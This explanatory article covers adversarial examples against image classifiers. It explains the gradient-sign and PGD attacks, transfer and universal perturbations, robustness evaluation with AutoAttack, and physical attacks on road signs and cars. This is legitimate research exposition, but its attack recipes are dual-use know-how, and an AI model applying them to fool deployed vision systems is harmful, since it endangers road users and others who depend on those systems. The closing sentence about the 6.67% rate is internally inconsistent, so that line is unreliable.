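# Why image classifiers fail on slightly altered and snowy pictures

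## What happened to the panda, and where does snow come in?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, along with a score for each label. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. A computer tunes the weights on a large collection of labelled pictures. On some standard tests, these classifiers label photographs as accurately as people do, but they also make errors that hardly any person would make. A change too faint to see can switch the label, and so can falling snow, an unusual background or an odd viewpoint. The classifier may give the wrong label a score close to 100%.

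The best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), involves a photograph of a panda. The researchers used it to demonstrate a quick way to fool GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard test collection. GoogLeNet classified the original photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then shifted the pixel values up or down by 0.007, on the network's internal scale, in a pattern computed from the network itself. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet now classified it as a gibbon, a small long-armed ape, with 99.3% confidence.

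The documented wrong label for the panda is gibbon, not gorilla. The AI company OpenAI gives that label in its retelling, as does Goodfellow in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an article he wrote later to clear up misunderstandings about the work.

GoogLeNet's score for "panda" was never very high, and the network was far more confident when it wrongly answered "gibbon". When Goodfellow and colleagues gave it the added pattern alone, its top label was "nematode", a kind of worm, at only 8.2%, so the pattern contained no hidden gibbon. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that people see nothing in the pattern either, even when it is magnified, and that this particular image has only a limited ability to fool other networks, or GoogLeNet itself after a geometric change such as a rotation.

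Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The perturbation is the set of changes added to the pixel values. The budget, written ε, is here the maximum change to any single value, and all the values may change. The perturbation doesn't have to be invisible, as Elsayed and colleagues point out, though it was in the panda case. The model does have to make a mistake, so someone must decide what the right answer is. The working rule is to keep the label that people gave the clean picture, on the assumption that a small perturbation doesn't turn a panda into something else.

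### How small is 0.007?

An ordinary colour image file stores three whole numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, ranging from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (full strength). Programs usually rescale these numbers before passing them to a network, but they don't all do it the same way. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) lists several common methods. One divides the stored value by 255 and subtracts 0.5, so that one step in the file becomes 1/255, or about 0.0039. Another maps the values onto a range from −1 to 1, where one step becomes 2/255, or about 0.0078. A figure of 0.007 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale.

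In the caption to the panda figure, Goodfellow and colleagues match 0.007 to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts it to real numbers. This fits a scale from −1 to 1, where 0.007 is about nine tenths of one step out of 255. A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Why do I have to substract 0.5 and multiply 2*, gives the same range for Inception v1, another name for GoogLeNet. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.007 would be almost two steps, and the caption would be wrong. The scale was therefore very probably −1 to 1, which would make the change to each value slightly smaller than the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

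Sources disagree on whether an 8-bit file can store the altered panda. Goodfellow later wrote that he and his co-authors had made the change on 32-bit values inside the computer, and that it was too small to alter the 8-bit picture used for publication. If so, the "gibbon" in print has the same pixel values as the ordinary panda. Elsayed and colleagues also state that a standard 8-bit PNG file cannot hold the perturbation. Bu and colleagues conclude instead that converting the picture to whole numbers should lose almost nothing, because the step size corresponds to the smallest bit.

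The disagreement is about rounding. *DMS* (2024), a paper on attacks that survive being written to a file, lists three ways to turn a fractional pixel value into a whole number: round up, cut off the decimals, or round to the nearest whole number. The perturbation moves a stored value of 120 to roughly 120.9 or 119.1. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives 121 or 119, so the change survives and grows slightly. Cutting off the decimals gives 120 or 119, which removes every upward shift and keeps the downward ones. "Cannot be saved" is therefore too strong as a general statement, because a file that can't store a change of 0.9 can still store a change of 1 in the same direction, which is just as invisible. Only testing GoogLeNet could show whether it would still output "gibbon" for the rounded picture.

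The doubt matters less for the wider question, because other attacks do fit into ordinary files. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) got a later Google network, Inception v3, to misclassify pictures by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. They counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after they rounded every value to a whole number. When rounding spoiled an attack, they repaired it by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

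Ignoring rounding can greatly reduce an attack's success rate, though. Bu and colleagues ran 20 published attack and verification tools, mostly at their default settings, and compared success before and after converting the results to whole pixel values. Fourteen did worse after conversion. One of Carlini and Wagner's attacks fell from 100% to 10% on Inception v3, although the default run may leave out the repair step. A method that changes pixel values only by whole numbers stayed at 100% on the same network. The panda method's success rate barely changed, from 98.61% to 98.58%, but that test used handwritten digits and allowed far larger changes to the image, so it is weak evidence about the panda.

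### From pixels to a percentage

The confidence figures in the panda case come out of a calculation in two stages. In the first, the network turns the rescaled pixel values, layer by layer, into one raw score for each label. These raw scores are the logits. They can be negative, and they have no fixed ceiling. In the second stage a formula called softmax converts the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. For a label *i* with logit *z*ᵢ, on a list of *n* labels, the formula is

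$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_n}}$$

where *e* is a constant, about 2.718. Expressed as a percentage, *p*ᵢ is the classifier's confidence in label *i*, and the label with the largest value becomes the answer.

For example, suppose a classifier has three labels, and a small change to the picture lowers the panda logit by one and raises the gibbon logit by five.

| Label | Logit before | Confidence before | Logit after | Confidence after |
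|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 2.0 | 66.5% | 1.0 | 0.7% |
| Gibbon | 1.0 | 24.5% | 6.0 | 99.1% |
| School bus | 0.0 | 9.0% | 0.0 | 0.2% |

Before the change, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. They add up to 11.11, and 7.39 is 66.5% of that. After the change, the gibbon's exponential is about 403, far larger than the other two. Only the gaps between logits affect the percentages, so adding ten points to all three logits would change nothing. Each extra point of lead multiplies the odds between two labels by about 2.7, so a lead of five points means odds of 148 to 1. Reaching 99% confidence therefore takes a smaller change in the raw scores than a reader might expect.

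The calculation also has no step that checks the answer against anything outside the network. Softmax divides 100% among the listed labels even if the picture shows none of them. Goodfellow reports that one network he and his colleagues tested confidently labelled roughly 70% of random-noise images as horses. He also describes an experiment in which they added more and more of a perturbation to a photograph of a car. The logits kept changing almost linearly long after the image had stopped resembling a real photograph, and the confidence became extreme as a result.

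Throughout the 2014 experiments, classifiers gave wrong answers with high confidence. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can see a change of this size but can still read the digits. A simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A more elaborate one, called a maxout network, got fewer wrong (89.4%) but had a higher average confidence, 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, which holds very small photographs in ten classes, they used a budget of 0.1, and a similar network got 87.15% of the altered pictures wrong, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the incorrect labels.

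Some designs are less confident when they are wrong. The same researchers tried a radial basis function network, which gives a high score only to inputs close to particular stored points. It still mislabelled 55.4% of the altered digits, but its confidence dropped sharply on those mistakes. Such networks handle ordinary variation between pictures poorly, so they can't readily replace the usual kind. Still, they show that overconfidence depends on the model and how people train it, and that a confidence score is useful only to the extent that evidence shows it tracks the real error rate.

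### Training pictures and the pictures that come later

That evidence normally comes from a test. Developers divide their labelled pictures into a training set, which the computer uses to tune the weights, and a test set, which they hold back until the tuning is over. The classifier's accuracy is the share of test pictures it gets right. Holding pictures back guards against a classifier that has merely memorised its examples.

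Testing a classifier on pictures held out from training doesn't guard against a change in the kind of picture. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes how most of machine learning assumes that all training and test examples come independently from the same distribution, meaning the same source with the same mix of subjects, cameras, places and weather. If a developer collects every picture in summer and then splits them into training and test sets, both sets contain only summer pictures. Even an excellent test score is then very little evidence of how well the classifier will work in January.

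Distribution shift is a difference between the pictures in a classifier's training set and the pictures it is given later, which researchers then call out-of-distribution. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a model that starts to fail when it is used in a different season from the one in its training pictures and there is now snow on the ground. In the lecturer's less visible examples, a manufacturer updates the cameras on Google's Street View cars, which slightly changes the statistics of the images, or a once-rare category becomes common.

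The altered panda is also out-of-distribution, in the sense that a camera would be unlikely to produce that exact combination of pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a "Potemkin village" that is convincing on naturally occurring pictures but is exposed as fake by inputs that hardly ever occur naturally. But calling both the panda and the snowy street out-of-distribution hides a difference that matters for almost everything else about them.

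### Changes that someone searched for, and changes that simply occur

The researchers used the network's weights to find which direction to change each pixel value in the panda picture so that the network's error would rise the most within the limit on the perturbation's size. The perturbation works because of its precise pattern. Random noise of the same size usually doesn't change the label, because its many small effects on the scores tend to cancel.

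In a control experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues also found that training on random changes gave almost no protection against crafted ones. They trained one maxout network on digits with a random shift of fixed size added to each pixel, and another on digits with random shifts of varying size. When they attacked these networks with crafted perturbations, the error rates were 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without random shifts.

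Snow can turn a dark pixel white, a change hundreds of times larger than any made to the panda picture, and everyone can see it. But unlike the changes to the panda picture, snow isn't designed to fool the classifier. The same flakes would fall in front of the camera whatever program classified its pictures, and most possible arrangements of flakes are not the one that would most mislead a given network.

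The two kinds of failure therefore need different tests. For crafted changes, the tester checks whether any perturbation within a small size limit causes an error, and a single successful attack counts as a failure on that picture. For natural changes, the tester measures how often errors occur across the snow, fog or camera faults that the classifier is likely to encounter. A classifier can do well on the second test and still fail the first.

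Adversarial examples and snow also pose different practical risks. Goodfellow concedes that adversarial examples are very unlikely to occur naturally; they become a practical danger when there is an actual adversary, such as a spammer trying to get past a filter. Snow occurs naturally, so it can cause failures without an adversary.

Snow can cause errors in two ways. Falling snow can cover or wash out the details that the classifier's scores depend on. Snow on the ground can mislead a model that relies on the background. For example, if the wolves in the training pictures mostly stand in snow, the model may label a husky in snow as a wolf.

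## How can a change too small to see flip the label?

A crafted perturbation can be tiny because its many small effects on the scores all push the same way instead of cancelling. Researchers found such changes a year before the panda picture, by a slower route. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from a correctly labelled picture, chose a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change that would produce it. Finding the true smallest change is very hard, so they settled for an approximation. A standard optimisation routine called L-BFGS adjusted the pixel values to make this quantity as small as possible:

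$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x + r,\; l)$$

Here *x* is the picture, *r* is the perturbation and *l* is the wrong label. The first term penalises large perturbations. The second term, the loss, is high when the network gives label *l* a low confidence. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms. The researchers searched over values of *c* for one that gave a small perturbation and still produced the wrong label.

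The method worked on every picture and every network the researchers tested. AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, labeled the altered versions of one set of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich", although they looked almost identical to the originals. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

They also compared crafted changes with random noise on handwritten digits, and the size of a change poorly predicted how much it lowered accuracy. Crafted changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel cut a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable to people, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right.

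### One step along the sign of the gradient

L-BFGS is slow because it has to solve a new optimisation problem for each picture. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method, which they used on the panda picture.

The calculation starts from the loss for the correct label, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the classifier's confidence in that label. GoogLeNet's confidence of 57.7% in "panda" for the original picture gives a loss of about 0.55. For the altered picture, its confidence in "gibbon" was 99.3%, which left at most 0.7% for "panda", so the loss was about 5 or more. During training, the computer works out how fast the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Together, these rates of change form the gradient. An attacker keeps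 the weights fixed and uses the same procedure to compute the gradient for the pixel values.

This gives each pixel value a number *g*ᵢ, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. If the attacker changes each value by a small amount *η*ᵢ, the new loss *J* is approximately

$$J(x + \eta) \approx J(x) + g_1\eta_1 + g_2\eta_2 + \dots + g_n\eta_n$$

The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible, while no single change exceeds the budget ε. Each term involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. Where *g*ᵢ is positive, the best choice is to raise the value by the full ε. Where it is negative, the best choice is to lower the value by the full ε. In both cases the term adds ε times the absolute value of *g*ᵢ to the loss. The whole perturbation is therefore

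$$\eta = \varepsilon \; \text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

where ∇ₓ*J* is the list of all the *g*ᵢ and "sign" replaces each of them with +1 or −1 (or 0, if the gradient there is exactly zero).

This kind of budget, called L∞, limits the change to each pixel value separately, so changing an unimportant value as much as an important one doesn't reduce how much the others can change. An L2 budget instead limits the total length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing one value then leaves less room for changing the others, so the best single step is proportional to the gradient, with larger changes where the gradient is larger.

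The two budgets allow different changes to a picture. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of networks by their resistance to attack, uses an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of L2 length about 1.74, over three times the L2 limit. The L2 limit, in turn, lets an attacker change one value by half its full range, which the L∞ limit rules out. A network that resists attacks within one budget may therefore not resist attacks within the other.

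The approximation in the derivation is most accurate for small changes. For logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted pixel values to choose between two labels, the sign step is exactly the most damaging change. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and a sign step with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The pattern they added looked nothing like a 3 or a 7. For deeper networks, the sign step only approximates the most damaging change, but it still flipped the labels of the panda and most of the handwritten digits they altered.

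### How tiny changes add up

An example shows how a change of 0.007 can matter. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 input values because each pixel has three colour values. Suppose a classifier computes the gibbon logit by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding the results, and the weights have an average absolute size of 0.01.

Changing one input value by 0.007 moves the logit by about 0.00007, which is negligible. But if the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative weight, all the small effects have the same sign:

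$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times 0.007 \approx 10.5$$

With random signs, most of the effects cancel. The remainder typically grows with the square root of the number of values, which is about 388 here, so the logit moves by only about 388 × 0.00007, or 0.03.

Raising a label's logit by 10.5 multiplies its odds by *e* to the power 10.5, which is about 36,000. Suppose the classifier was 99.9% confident in "panda" and 0.1% in "gibbon", odds of 999 to 1 in favour of the panda. If the gibbon logit rises by 10.5 and the panda logit stays the same, the odds become about 36 to 1 in favour of the gibbon, a confidence of about 97%. Random signs would change the odds by about 3%, leaving the confidence in "panda" at about 99.9%.

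How far the logit moves depends in large part on the number of input values. With the same weights and the same ε, the logit for a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels would move by only about 0.05. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the effect on the score can grow with the size of the picture even though the largest change to any one value does not.

The weights in this example are invented, and a real network is a long chain of sums with other operations between them. The arithmetic shows that a classifier can become highly confident in a wrong label without a large change anywhere in the picture. Researchers disagree about whether near-linear behaviour is the main reason real networks fail.

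### Many small steps

In a deep network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so the direction that looked best at the start may stop being the best one partway along. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, recomputes the direction as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack networks and to train more resistant ones. Each step has the form

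$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J)\right)$$

The attack usually begins at a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient there and moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The symbol Π stands for the projection, which pulls any value that has strayed outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a stored value starts at 120 and the budget is 8 out of 255. The value may then range from 112 to 128, and if a step takes it to 129, the projection sets it to 128. (The word "descent" is confusing, because the attack climbs the loss. The name comes from treating this as descent on the negative of the loss.)

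Mądry and colleagues trained a network for CIFAR-10 on PGD attacks that used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. The network got 87.3% of unaltered pictures right. Its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Testing with only the one-step method would have overstated the network's accuracy against the twenty-step attack by more than ten percentage points.

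A search that climbs step by step can get stuck on a minor peak and miss a higher one. To test for this, the same researchers ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. This held up fairly well for their own kind of network. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later tested a CIFAR-10 network from that work with a stronger set of attacks and measured 44.0% accuracy under attack, compared with the reported 47.0%. For some other networks, PGD misses most of the errors. Even so, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

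All of these methods come in two versions. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label and accepts whatever wrong label results. The gradient sign formula is untargeted, so the attack on the panda picture didn't aim for "gibbon" in particular. A targeted attack, such as the search that produced the AlexNet ostriches, lowers the loss for a label that the attacker has chosen. The one-step method does this by subtracting the sign of the gradient for the chosen label, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains.

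### Fooling a network without seeing inside it

Computing a gradient normally requires the network's weights. An attack is white-box if the attacker has full access to the network, and black-box if the attacker has only its outputs or no access at all. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides black-box attacks by what the attacker can use. Some attacks query the network and get its scores, others get only the label from it, and transfer attacks need no queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker alters the picture to fool a substitute network and hopes that it also fools the target.

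Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed this in 2013. They split the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other. Perturbations crafted for the first network raised the second network's error rate to 26.2% but the third's to only 5.9%, compared with about 2.5% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations to a typical size of 0.1 per pixel, the second network's error rate rose to 98% and the third's to 43%, while equally large random noise caused less than 3%. So perturbations can transfer even between networks with no training pictures in common, although much less reliably and mostly when the changes are larger.

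Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets scattered among ordinary pictures, which random sampling would hardly ever hit. That would make transfer hard to explain, because two networks would need to have pockets in the same places. Goodfellow and colleagues followed a digit along the gradient sign direction and found broad, continuous stretches of wrong answers. They argue that the exact point matters little, since a perturbation only has to be large enough and point roughly the right way, and that networks trained on the same task end up with similar directions. When a maxout network and a simple softmax classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The agreement with a radial basis function network was only 54.3%, so the explanation fits some designs better than others.

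Wang and colleagues measured transfer on 1,000 larger, ImageNet-type photographs, with a budget of 16/255. They crafted the altered pictures on ResNet-50, a widely used network, and tested them on other networks. The table gives the share of pictures each network mislabelled.

| Untargeted attack crafted on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient sign step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
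| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% |

Taking ten plain steps makes the attack almost perfect on ResNet-50 but worse on the other networks, because the perturbation fits ResNet-50 too closely. Momentum, which carries over part of the previous direction at each step, reduces this problem. OPS, a much more elaborate method, combines gradients from many randomly transformed versions of the picture, so that the perturbation can't depend on the fine details of one calculation. It succeeds on more than 90% of the pictures even against ViT, a vision transformer with a very different internal design from ResNet-50, so the weak transfer of early attacks didn't protect networks against later ones.

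Making an unfamiliar network give one particular wrong label is harder. In the same benchmark, one targeted method produced the chosen label for every picture on ResNet-50 but for only 0.9% of them on ViT. After 300 steps, a better targeted method, L2T, succeeded for 41.5% of the pictures on ViT and 80.5% on VGG-16.

### One pattern for most pictures

Szegedy's search and the gradient sign method produce a new perturbation for every picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern that works on almost any photograph. Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of training pictures. If the current pattern already changes a picture's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that would flip that picture's label, adds it to the pattern, and trims the result back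 to the size limit. It goes through the set repeatedly until the pattern fools a large enough share of the pictures.

They built patterns from 10,000 pictures that changed no pixel value by more than 10 out of 255, and tried them on 50,000 other pictures. Across six networks, the pattern made for each network changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of its labels. For GoogLeNet, the network in the panda case, the figure was 78.9%. These are changes from the network's own earlier answers, so they include some pictures it had already got wrong. Even a pattern built from 500 pictures, which could cover at most half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

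The patterns also worked on networks they weren't made for. The one made for the network VGG-19 changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five networks, and the one made for GoogLeNet changed 39% to 46%. An attacker who has such a pattern only has to add it to each new picture, without computing a gradient or anything else.

When a random pattern and the universal pattern both had an L2 length of 2,000 on the 0-to-255 scale, about 4% of the length of an average picture, the random pattern changed 10% of one network's labels and the universal pattern changed 85%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain the gap with the geometry of decision boundaries, the borders in the space of all possible pictures where a network switches from one label to another. They computed the direction to the nearest border for many pictures and found that a small set of directions accounts for most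 of the variation, which would let a single pattern push many pictures across a border. A random pattern built only from the 100 most important directions changed nearly 38% of the labels on new pictures.

Adding universal patterns to the training pictures helped only a little. The researchers trained one network further on pictures altered with a mixture of ten patterns, then computed a new pattern for it. The new pattern changed 76.2% of the labels, compared with 93.7% before the extra training. Repeating the process brought no further improvement.

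### Why a robustness score is an upper limit

Researchers can compare how well networks withstand such changes by using robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly under every perturbation within a stated size limit. Croce and colleagues note that computing this share exactly is generally infeasible, because there are far too many possible perturbations to check and no known shortcut for large networks.

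Testers estimate robust accuracy by running attacks and counting the pictures the network still labels correctly. Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 clean pictures correctly, and an attack finds successful perturbations for 300 of them. The measured robust accuracy is 60%. If a different attack then succeeds on 50 of the remaining 600, the figure falls to 55%. A successful attack proves that a picture is vulnerable, but an attack can fail even when a working perturbation exists, so the true robust accuracy may be lower than the measured figure but can't be higher.

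When a network is almost 100% confident in the correct label, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so close to zero that the computer may round it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the network looks more robust than it is. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can cause this without changing the predicted labels. Croce and Hein show the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019). An improved version of PGD using the cross-entropy loss left the network's accuracy at 79.7%, compared with 81.3% on clean pictures. Other attacks lowered it to 40.2%.

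Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to catch such cases without anyone having to adjust settings for each network. It runs four attacks in turn:

- a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss
- the same method aimed at nine wrong labels in turn, with a loss that stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a constant
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label
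- Square Attack, which tries random changes and reads the network's scores, and so needs no gradient

AutoAttack counts a picture as correctly classified only if the network still labels it correctly under all four of its attacks. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 networks from published papers on defences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one network, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. One network for recognising digits fell from a reported robust accuracy of 64.25% to 0%. These defences date from 2020 or earlier, but AutoAttack is still in use. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench, which relies on AutoAttack, the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field.

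AutoAttack's figures are also upper limits on robustness. RobustBench excludes networks that rely on randomness, have zero gradients or solve an optimisation problem for each picture, because these designs can make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust. Croce and colleagues also invite outsiders to build attacks tailored to particular networks, and record the lower figure if one succeeds. Certified methods give a lower limit by proving that no perturbation within the budget can change the label of certain pictures. This limit is reliable, but it is often far below the network's real robustness, especially if the developers didn't build certification into the training.

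## Do altered images fool cameras, road-sign readers and commercial AI models?

An attacker who alters an image file can set the exact pixel values the network receives. A phone or a car takes its own picture, so an attacker can change only what is in front of the lens. Altered objects can still fool a network this way, but attacks that work well on research networks have mostly failed on commercial cars.

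In an early test for *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and gave the cropped photos back to the network. They held the phone roughly straight above the page in normal indoor light, without controlling the angle or distance exactly. Each test used 102 randomly chosen photographs. The table gives the share that the network labelled correctly with a budget of 16/255.

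| Attack | Clean pictures, photographed | Altered pictures, as files | Altered pictures, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient sign step | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Many steps away from the correct label | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The one-step attack worked almost as well on photos of printed images as on the original files, while the attack that had been most effective on the files became the least effective. Kurakin and colleagues think that many-step attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy. In separate tests with digital effects, changing the brightness or contrast rarely undid an attack, while blur, noise or JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the many-step ones.

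The size of the perturbation also mattered. When it was limited to 2/255, the network still labelled 54.5% of the photographed one-step pictures correctly, compared with 65.7% of the clean ones. The panda's perturbation was less than half that limit. But an attacker can choose which picture to use. When the researchers kept only pictures whose digital files had already confidently fooled the network, the one-step attack at 16/255 cut accuracy on the photos to 5.1%.

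### The moving-camera objection

Distance, angle and light can change the pattern that a car's camera records. Suppose an attacker prints a checkerboard of tiny dots, alternately 8 brightness steps too bright and 8 too dark. If each camera pixel covers one dot up close, then from twice as far away it covers four, two of each kind, and records their average, so the pattern disappears. Tilting the camera changes which dots fall on the same pixel, and sun or shade changes how large the differences are. A coarser pattern survives distance better, but people can see it more easily.

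Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this makes altered stop signs a minor threat, because an approaching car sees a sign from many distances and could take a majority vote over the video frames. They tested YOLO, a detector, which finds objects in a scene as well as labelling them. They let the gradient sign attacks change pixel values by up to 51 out of 255, far more than in most work on image files.

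At half a metre, YOLO found 65% of the clean printed signs and 29% of the signs altered with a many-step attack. At a metre and a half, it found 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack made almost no difference, but YOLO also missed most of the clean signs. The researchers then put a camera on a car's windscreen, attached larger prints, still smaller than a real sign, to a real stop sign one at a time, and drove towards them. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. It labelled one a "sports ball" for two frames and identified it correctly in the rest.

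Some of Lu and colleagues' results didn't fit a simple rule that altered signs are less effective from further away. Signs with a coarser pattern, which they had made to fool a sign classifier, reduced recognition more at the greater distance. At half a metre, 47% were recognised, compared with 67% of clean signs, while at a metre and a half the figures were 7% and 30%. They concluded that each pattern works best at a particular distance, but left open whether anyone could build one that works from most viewpoints.

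### A turtle and some stickers

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found such patterns by including the changes of view in the search. Their method looks for altered surface colours *x*′ that make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\log P(y \mid t(x'))\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

Here *t* is a random view of the object, and 𝔼 means the average over all views. *P* is the network's confidence in the chosen wrong label *y*. The second term penalises visible differences *d* from the original colours *x*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step the program draws a batch of random views and follows the average gradient, so a pattern that works from only one angle scores poorly. For solid objects, each view is a computer rendering at a random distance, rotation and brightness.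 The researchers also simulated camera noise and the colour errors of their 3D printer.

Researchers 3D-printed a turtle altered to be classified as a rifle, a label chosen at random, and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier Inception v3 labelled it a rifle in 82 photos, gave another wrong label in 16, and recognised a turtle in only two. It labelled an altered baseball an espresso in 59 of 100 photos and gave another wrong label in 31. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. The method also worked across a larger set in simulation, where 200 altered objects received the chosen wrong label in 83.4% of views on average.

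This answered the question Lu and colleagues had asked, but a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation. Athalye and colleagues also had full access to the network they were fooling.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied a similar method to road signs. Attackers face extra limits with physical signs because printers can't reproduce every colour, a camera may not register a very faint change, and nobody can alter the background behind a sign. The researchers therefore confined the changes to a few patches that looked like graffiti, and searched for a pattern that worked across both real photographs of signs and simulated changes. They produced black and white stickers designed to make a classifier label a real stop sign "Speed Limit 45".

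Their classifier, which they had trained on 17 kinds of American sign, gave that answer from all 15 positions they tried, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. Its confidence ranged from 37% to 79%, compared with 99.3% in the panda case. When they filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour, the classifier gave the wrong answer in 84.8% of the frames they sampled.

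The researchers cut the sign out of each image by hand before passing it to the classifier, a step that is harder for a car. When they cropped the images semi-randomly instead, the classifier labeled about 70% of them "Speed Limit 45", although it still misclassified about 90% overall.

A car has to find the sign itself, so the dispute moved to detectors, which locate objects in an image. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) appeared in October, based on data that Eykholt and colleagues had shared. By December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), who had worked on that paper, had built physical objects that fooled detectors, though only with large perturbations (*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). Eykholt and colleagues also reported fooling the YOLO detector with an improved version of their method. The original objection therefore holds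 for faint patterns made for a single view, but not for conspicuous patterns made to work from many views.

### Cars on sale

Carmakers don't publish the networks in their sign readers, so attackers usually have to develop altered signs on a research network and rely on them fooling the car's network too. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. The researchers called this the first such success.

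A broader test gave much weaker results. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which Ningfei Wang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested four commercially available cars against published attacks. Some attacks were meant to hide a real sign and others to make a car see a sign that wasn't there. The attacks failed in 28 of 30 test combinations. Their overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced them. If the other two combinations worked every time, the overall rate would be exactly 6.67%.

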